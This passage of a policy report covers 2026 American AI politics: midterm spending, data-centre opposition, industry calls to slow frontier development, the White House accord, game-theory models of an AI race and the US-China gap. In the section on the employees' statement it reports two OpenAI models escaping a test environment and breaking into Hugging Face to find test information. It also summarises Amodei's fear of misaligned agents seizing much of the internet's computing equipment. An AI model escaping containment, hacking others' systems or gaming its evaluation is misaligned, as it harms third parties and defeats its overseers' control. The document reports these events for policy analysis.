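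When Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, it warned that laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI. But much of its advertising to Manhattan's Democrats attacked his past work for the data company Palantir, which had contracts with the immigration authorities. The group evidently thought voters would care more about immigration raids than about China or AI regulation, so the result is hard to read as a verdict on the RAISE Act. It could still discourage other legislators, who saw what happened to the legislator who wrote a fairly mild law. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

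The industry's spending was less effective in November. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, but their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. White (2026) calculates in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that they spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The groups still had many victories, but mostly in safe seats, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. For example, Leading the Future and Public First both planned to support the same Republican in Oklahoma.

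White's totals are better evidence about crypto than about AI, because the crypto industry probably paid for most of the losing campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics after a backlash from both parties, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still held $34 million.

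AI groups lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an interest in saying so, and many Republicans lost that day for reasons unrelated to AI. The midterms show that money could not rescue candidates in a bad year for their party, but not that voters chose candidates for their views on frontier AI.

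Local anger over data centres was the clearest link between AI and votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this anger helped shape several key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

### Data centres and the local veto

Data-centre developers usually need zoning approval from a local government, and often a water supply and a tax break. A few hundred residents can fill a council meeting and put members' seats at risk, so they have more direct influence over a data centre than any voter has over a training run. The pre-emption law Trump requested in December 2025 was not meant to override local decisions on data centres, except through general reforms to permits.

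Many communities have used their local powers to block or delay data centres. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's wells. In Chandler, Arizona, the former senator Kyrsten Sinema lobbied for a data centre. She warned officials that federal pre-emption was coming and urged them to approve the project while they could still set terms. The council rejected it 7–0 that December. Heatmap, an American energy news site, counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, which could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about a month, draws roughly 150 megawatts, so that electricity could have powered about 30 such clusters.

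States have moved more slowly. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres in June 2026, with Bores among the sponsors, but it needed Governor Hochul's signature to become law. Illinois's governor suspended tax breaks for data centres. In Utah, lawmakers told the investor Kevin O'Leary to shrink a planned 40,000-acre site by 75%, and he agreed to halve it. Transformer reports that labour unions, whose members build data centres, helped defeat restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Citizens' preferences can therefore fail to become policy because other citizens want different things, even where no company outspends them.

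A local refusal is not always final. In 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a large data centre. The developer and landowners sued. The township could not easily afford to fight the case, and it settled on terms that let the project go ahead.

### Is China behind the opposition?

Trump and some other Republicans say that China is stirring up opposition to data centres. In June 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the claim and asked the White House to investigate it further. China would plausibly try, because delays to American data centres would help Chinese companies and fake social media accounts are cheap.

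Even if a foreign campaign exists, it may not explain the opposition to data centres. Investigators would need evidence that it reached residents and changed their minds, and a request for more investigation is not that evidence. Residents have their own reasons to object, chiefly the electricity costs and water use that opponents named in Quinnipiac's March poll. In another survey, 26% of Americans supported building data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies. Propaganda would have had to persuade tens of millions of people to account for opposition this widespread.

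Some of the fake activism came from the industry's side. Leading the Future was behind several false Twitter accounts, including one for an invented anti-AI activist that posted violent rhetoric. Its sister organisation admitted to the accounts and called them parodies run by an outside vendor.

### Does refusal slow AI or move the building?

When a community opposes a data centre, the developer often moves it, sometimes not very far. In August 2025, Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and redesigned the cooling to use much less water. Two months later, Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. The opposition protected Tucson's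 water and Caledonia's fields but did not reduce the number of chips in use.

Whether many refusals add up to a slowdown depends on whether chips or sites with enough electricity are scarcer. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, expects supply to fall short of demand for "a long time". As long as chips are the scarcest input, those meant for a data centre that a county turns away will go to another site, and the world's total computing power will stay the same. If sites become scarcer than chips, each refusal will leave some chips idle. Construction is also showing signs of strain. Alphabet's projects were behind schedule in June, even as it raised $85 billion to build more.

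Refusing permission for data centers also affects all kinds of AI, not only frontier models. A council can't tell whether a building will be used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions, and the developer may decide only after it opens. A company short of space would probably protect its most important training runs and ration something else, such as cheap access for the public. It might also build abroad, where American voters have no say over zoning. OpenAI and its partners are already developing a very large site in Abu Dhabi.

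A nationwide limit would be harder to avoid. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, but Congress would have to pass it, and Congress has yet to vote even on a safety standard. A few states could do more than hundreds of counties. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres and Texas has some of the biggest new projects, so developers would struggle to replace either state quickly. Both have so far competed to attract data centres.

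## What happened when AI companies asked to be slowed down?

In 2026, the heads of most of the leading American AI companies said that their industry should slow down, although companies usually resist limits on what they make. For a few weeks in September, both the public and much of the industry supported slowing down, but no binding limit followed.

### From a promise to a request

Anthropic had promised to pause development unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision.

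In a June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic argued that the world would be better off if frontier developers were able to slow down or stop for a while (examined in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic expected to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others, because it thought a company stopping alone would only change who was in front.

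The offer required little of Anthropic because nobody could yet meet its conditions. But Amodei's proposal for licensing frontier models, published the same month, would have bound Anthropic regardless of what its rivals in other countries did. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he no longer thought transparency laws were enough.

### The employees' statement

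In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for information about the test they were taking. On 28 July, about a week after the news became public, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

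The signatories feared that recursive self-improvement might soon begin and outpace human control. They argued that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

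A government could meet this modest request by paying for research, without slowing anyone down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

The signatories also disagreed with one another, as their comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped companies would voluntarily design the mechanisms for pacing before the government stepped in. The statement is good evidence that many people inside the companies were worried, but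 weaker evidence that they would have accepted any particular law.

Some politicians welcomed the letter, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, who endorsed it and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The companies' staff had asked the government for help because companies could not slow down alone. But on 3 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws called on every frontier laboratory to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The sponsors still wanted government action, but they asked the companies to act first because they thought AI was probably moving too fast for government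 to keep up.

### Amodei's essay and its supporters

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the legislators published their appeal, less than a month after announcing that it would slow the model's development because of cybersecurity concerns. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki warned at about the same time that no laboratory had solved enough safety problems to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

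On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

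Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not want companies to stop training models. Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. They could learn a great deal from current models, so he thought even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. More time would also let the public deliberate.

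His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, the same access as an employee so that they could continuously monitor its training and safety work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

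Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz notes that Anthropic rents a lot of computing capacity from Musk, who therefore had a business reason to stay on good terms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

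Altman was the most specific of the three. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. OpenAI had already offered to work with other labs on safety, with or without government support. Neither company said what rate of progress would be slow enough.

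### The objections

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. He was more optimistic about AI than Amodei, and ABC News describes executives on his side as bristling at the suggestion that companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. If each company can make its own models safe, rivals don't need to agree on how fast to develop AI. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against this view, since OpenAI had not contained its own models and the harm fell on another company. But one could also conclude from the attack that companies need better containment, which they could build without slowing down together.

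Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that a few firms would write the rules under an antitrust waiver, an exemption from the laws against collusion. Cohere is much smaller than the companies that would have led the talks. A limit on the rate of progress could keep the leaders ahead by forbidding smaller companies to catch up quickly. The leaders could also choose safety tests that they already pass.

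Many critics suspected that the companies' real aim was protection from competition. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that what Amodei argued for would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic" and end open source, the practice of publishing models for anyone to use. Anthropic had said six weeks earlier that it had never advocated a ban on such models, as Willison notes. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argued that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, by two opponents of monopoly (Hanley and Rao, 2026), calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but proposes a way to structure safety talks without one.

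A company can be sincerely worried about a danger and also stand to gain from the response, so a profit motive doesn't show that the danger is invented. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and had not delayed its plan to go public. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them when they got in its way. He wants the government to write and enforce the rules. Amodei was also asking for legislation, so they disagree here mainly about how much the industry should shape it.

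### The president's refusal and the accord

On 29 September, three days after ruling out brakes on AI, President Donald Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He described AI as a contest with China in which there was no second place.

That afternoon he and the executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

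1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

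The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord provides no penalty for a company that ignores them. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". He also talked of a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

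Zuckerberg could sign the accord without giving up his objection, and he explained its terms to reporters. Amodei signed too, but said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The companies also gained from the meeting, because Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The outcome matched what Trump had been saying about AI all year, so the donation is not evidence that they bought it.

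### What the companies did next

Some companies kept the promises that depended only on them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

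These evaluators are a real improvement on the accord, whose auditors need not publish anything. Amodei compared them to the examiners who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit examiners because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators will stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who works alongside its staff for far less will probably apply for one. If the evaluators earned as much, he thinks the money would come from people invested in Anthropic. A more basic weakness is that a company can ask evaluators it invited to leave.

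AI companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and by early December OpenAI had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI did halt the launch of one model on 28 September because of safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

The releases don't prove that the companies broke their word, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. If a company releases three models when it would otherwise have released four, it has slowed down, but outsiders see only the three, so it is hard to hold companies to voluntary pacing. Embedded evaluators could tell the public whether a company was delaying work for safety, but only if someone had first defined what pace was too fast.

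By 2 December Amodei had published a second essay that came closer to a definition. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

### Why no binding limit followed

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard explanation for the companies' position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two AI companies each value the possible outcomes, in invented units, as follows:

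| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | 3 | 1 |
| This company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets one unit more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when both could have had 3. Talking doesn't change these payoffs, but a fine of more than one unit for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company. So a company might sincerely ask for a rule while continuing to do what the rule would forbid.

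In the model, every company prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race. Zuckerberg apparently did not, so a fine would have forced Meta to slow down against its wishes rather than freeing it from a race it wanted to leave. The other companies could hardly slow down much while a rival with Meta's resources refused.

Only a government can impose such a fine, and antitrust law makes a private substitute risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that they could treat a joint pause this way because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

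Even if judges weighed the benefits, they might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. A company that lost in court could owe triple damages. The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

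Companies could reduce the antitrust risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell them when to stop. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. An earlier Lawfare article suggests that federal agencies could also promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research, though state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

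However, antitrust law explains less than it seems to. A company may lawfully slow down on its own, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Companies may also lobby together for a law, but these companies agreed on the need to pace AI without agreeing on a bill that Congress could pass. OpenAI did not want federal evaluators to have the power to block releases, and Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the one Congress already had.

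The companies also had a financial reason not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for share sales of possibly record size, and investors pay less for a company that promises to grow more slowly than its rivals. OpenAI postponed its sale beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, which is some of the best evidence that its concern was sincere. Anthropic continued preparing for its sale.

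President Trump's refusal probably mattered most. He could have asked Congress for a law and told the Justice Department how to treat safety agreements in the meantime. His administration had shown in June that it could restrict frontier models in a single evening. He refused because he thought the country was far ahead of China and would gain nothing by slowing down. The companies responsible for that lead disagreed with him about the danger but did not change his mind. Amodei had argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Trump evidently did not believe this, or did not think the gain in safety was worth testing the claim.

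### Agreement without consent

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between Amodei's essay and the accord, 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. Leaders at four of the five best-known American developers had said much the same. September 2026 still produced no limit, which suggests that wide agreement is not enough to limit a strategic technology.

The agreement was shallower than it looks from those numbers. Poll respondents, employees and executives all favoured slowing down in general, but nobody had asked them to accept the same rule with the same drawbacks. Executives had the most to lose from a strict rule and were the vaguest about what it should contain. The episode also covered only one president and less than three months, which is too short for Congress to pass a major law even with his support.

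Several of the companies had stopped opposing a slowdown in principle, but Trump still refused one, citing national security. This weakens the idea that industry lobbying is the only thing preventing voters from getting a limit, and supports the sceptics' view that a government will openly reject a limit when it thinks a strategic lead is at stake.

A private pact among the companies might have given the public the slower pace it wanted, but voters would not have chosen the terms or been able to enforce them. Any company could have left as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise in February. Gomez and Karpf were right to ask who would write the rules, even if a slowdown was a good idea. Public consent would have required Congress to vote on a specific limit, and by early December neither chamber had voted on one.

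## Does restraint by one country hand the lead to its rival?

Trump objected that slowing down would throw away the United States' lead over China. Many people who fear AI accept part of this argument. Before he called for pacing, Amodei argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

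The argument for racing is strongest when it starts from the dangers of AI. Frontier models can already find and exploit flaws in widely used software. If they also speed up AI research, a country that is a few months ahead may extend its lead every month, and a country that pauses may never catch up. Its rival would then decide how carefully anyone builds the most powerful systems. Slowing down alone would not protect a country from an AI that escaped human control, because the rival's AI could escape too. A developer also needs a large lead to stop and test a model without falling behind. If a dictatorship took a decisive lead, citizens of democracies might lose the power to decide anything about AI, including whether to limit it.

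### A race with a chance of disaster

Suppose two states each choose to race or hold back. Without a disaster, the payoffs are the same as for the two AI companies considered earlier. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Now suppose racing can cause a disaster, such as the escape of an AI system that nobody can shut down. If it does, both states get −6 instead, even if only one raced. The chance of disaster is p if one state races and q if both do.

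If p is 5%, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−6) = 3.5. The table gives the expected payoff in each situation.

| Chance of disaster | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, q = 5% | 3 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 1.6 | Always race |
| p = 20%, q = 20% | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | Copy the rival |
| p = 20%, q = 40% | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Always restrain |

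When the chance of disaster is 5% either way, the states face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies. Both race, and each has an expected payoff of 1.6 instead of the 3 it could have had if both had held back.

At 20% either way, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each settles for a hare if he doubts the others. Each state now prefers to match its rival's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. With these payoffs, a state should choose restraint if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to do the same. Two states that both want restraint can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

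International relations scholars call this trap the security dilemma. The steps a state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, so the rival takes similar steps. Robert Jervis argued in his classic 1978 analysis that the dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks.

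If a second racer raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, a state is better off holding back even if its rival races. Its expected payoff is still negative, at −0.4, but racing would lower it to −1.2.

The numbers are illustrative, and the dispute over restraint is largely about p and q. With these payoffs, racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if p is below 10%. Racing against a rival that is already racing is worthwhile unless q is well above p. If p and q are equal, a state should always match a racing rival, however terrible the disaster, because holding back does nothing to prevent it. The case for unilateral restraint therefore depends on whether one country's restraint would make a disaster much less likely. It might if the leader's models are the most dangerous or if the rival learns from them, but it would do little if a disaster could come just as easily from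 the country in second place.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and one confident government is enough to start a race that the other would rather avoid. If Washington puts both chances at 5% and Beijing puts both at 20%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race in response. A government that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster will race if its rival does, at any value of q below 100%.

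If the states compete over many generations of AI, a repeated game may be a better model than a single choice. In the 5% case, a state gains 0.5 units by breaking a period of mutual restraint, but loses 1.4 units in every later round in which its rival races in response. The prospect of those losses could keep both states restrained, as long as each can see what the other is doing. It would not deter them if the winner of one round gets an advantage so large that there is no next round.

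### The number of teams and what they know

A race between two governments is also a race between the companies in their countries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between any number of teams, each of which chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

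In the model's equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its own level of safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Doubling the number of teams or the enmity between them therefore halves each team's level of safety, unless the figure was above 1 before the doubling. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

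| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Reducing enmity always makes the race safer. With two teams that know everything about each other, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

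Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows it is close behind may cut safety to overtake, and the leader then has to cut safety to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to complete safety. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. This supports the hawks' claim that a large lead allows the leader to be cautious.

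The real race has many teams that know a lot about each other. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens in China, and public rankings compare their models within days of release. The model supports merging teams, but it also shows why any agreement would be difficult. The paper presenting the model acknowledges that states need information about each other to build trust, and the same information can make them less careful if the agreement fails.

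### How far ahead is the United States?

American AI models are months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models reached the same level an average of seven months later, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing body, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

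In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and observers disagreed about how it compared with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which builds the parts of a program that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. He suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

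Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different measures. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October. But a small difference in score can represent months of work if both countries' scores rise slowly. The gap also varies by skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking, which matters more to security than front-end coding does. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic used to find weaknesses in encryption. An American lead of four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for released models.

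The lead in computing power is far larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

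China will struggle to close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has about a seventh of the computing power. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

A country with so much less computing power can stay within months of the leader because following takes less of it than leading. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models. But if AI starts to do most AI research, how many AI researchers a country can run will depend on its chips. The American advantage in computing power could then turn into a much larger lead in models. That would give the United States more room for caution, though hawks could answer that it would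 also make racing more rewarding.

### How much of the lead would a slowdown use up?

If normal progress counts as a pace of 1, simple arithmetic shows how long a lead would last:

duration of the lead = size of the lead ÷ (rival's pace − own pace)

If the United States were seven months ahead and slowed to half its normal pace while China continued as before, the lead would last 14 months. A four-month lead would last eight months. If the United States slowed only to 80% of its normal pace, the seven-month lead would last almost three years.

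Some limits would reduce the American lead much less than others. A mandatory one-month wait between finishing a model and releasing it would delay each release by a month, but the delays would not add up if companies kept working on the next model in the meantime. Compulsory safety standards, the policy voters favour, could delay companies by less than even the smallest estimate of the lead. Stopping development for a year would turn a seven-month lead into a five-month deficit if China kept its normal pace. Amodei hoped to gain one or two years, but on these estimates a slowdown that long would end the American lead unless China also slowed down.

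If the United States slowed down, China might slow down too, without intending to. Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and a slower frontier would give them less to copy. If the United States slowed to half its pace and this reduced China's to three-quarters, a seven-month lead would last 28 months instead of 14. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. It would also weaken as Chinese companies caught up, because they would have to make the next advances themselves.

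### Do export controls lengthen the lead?

Export controls lengthen the lead by slowing the rival, and they have held back China's chip industry. Epoch AI expects that through 2030, American restrictions on chipmaking machines will limit Huawei's manufacturer to about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei's output is now limited most by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

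Smuggling weakens the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the country's computing power. Some of the chips may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

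The American government has also weakened its own export controls. Early in 2026 it allowed sales to China of the H200, a more advanced Nvidia chip than the H100. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that the United States was "essentially equipping its leading strategic competitor". The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked the first imports, so the sales may have helped China less than critics feared. Still, the administration was willing to risk part of the American lead in AI for chip sales, even though it will not slow development at home for fear of losing that lead.

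In November it changed direction. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes a new Commerce Department rule restricting access to data centres outside China, on which Chinese developers had relied for advanced chips. American companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two measures were delaying new models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine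 months.

If Moonshot's forecast held for the whole Chinese industry, the United States could halve its own pace without losing its lead. This is why one might support both pacing and tighter controls, as Anthropic does. In July the company called for stricter controls to extend the American lead, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

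However, the gap in models has not grown much in the four years since the controls began. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the controls, because developers can train on the outputs of American models without the chips needed to build comparable models themselves. Chinese chips are also improving. The food-delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, entirely on Chinese processors. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. The gap might have closed without the controls, so its size doesn't show that they failed. They have probably preserved a lead of some months in models and a much larger lead in computing power.

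The controls also worsen the security dilemma. American officials see them as protection, but Chinese officials see them as an attempt to keep their country weak, which gives China a reason to build a domestic chip industry whatever the expense. The controls give the United States time to be careful, but they also make Chinese officials less likely to believe that caution is the purpose.

### Would being first give a lasting advantage?

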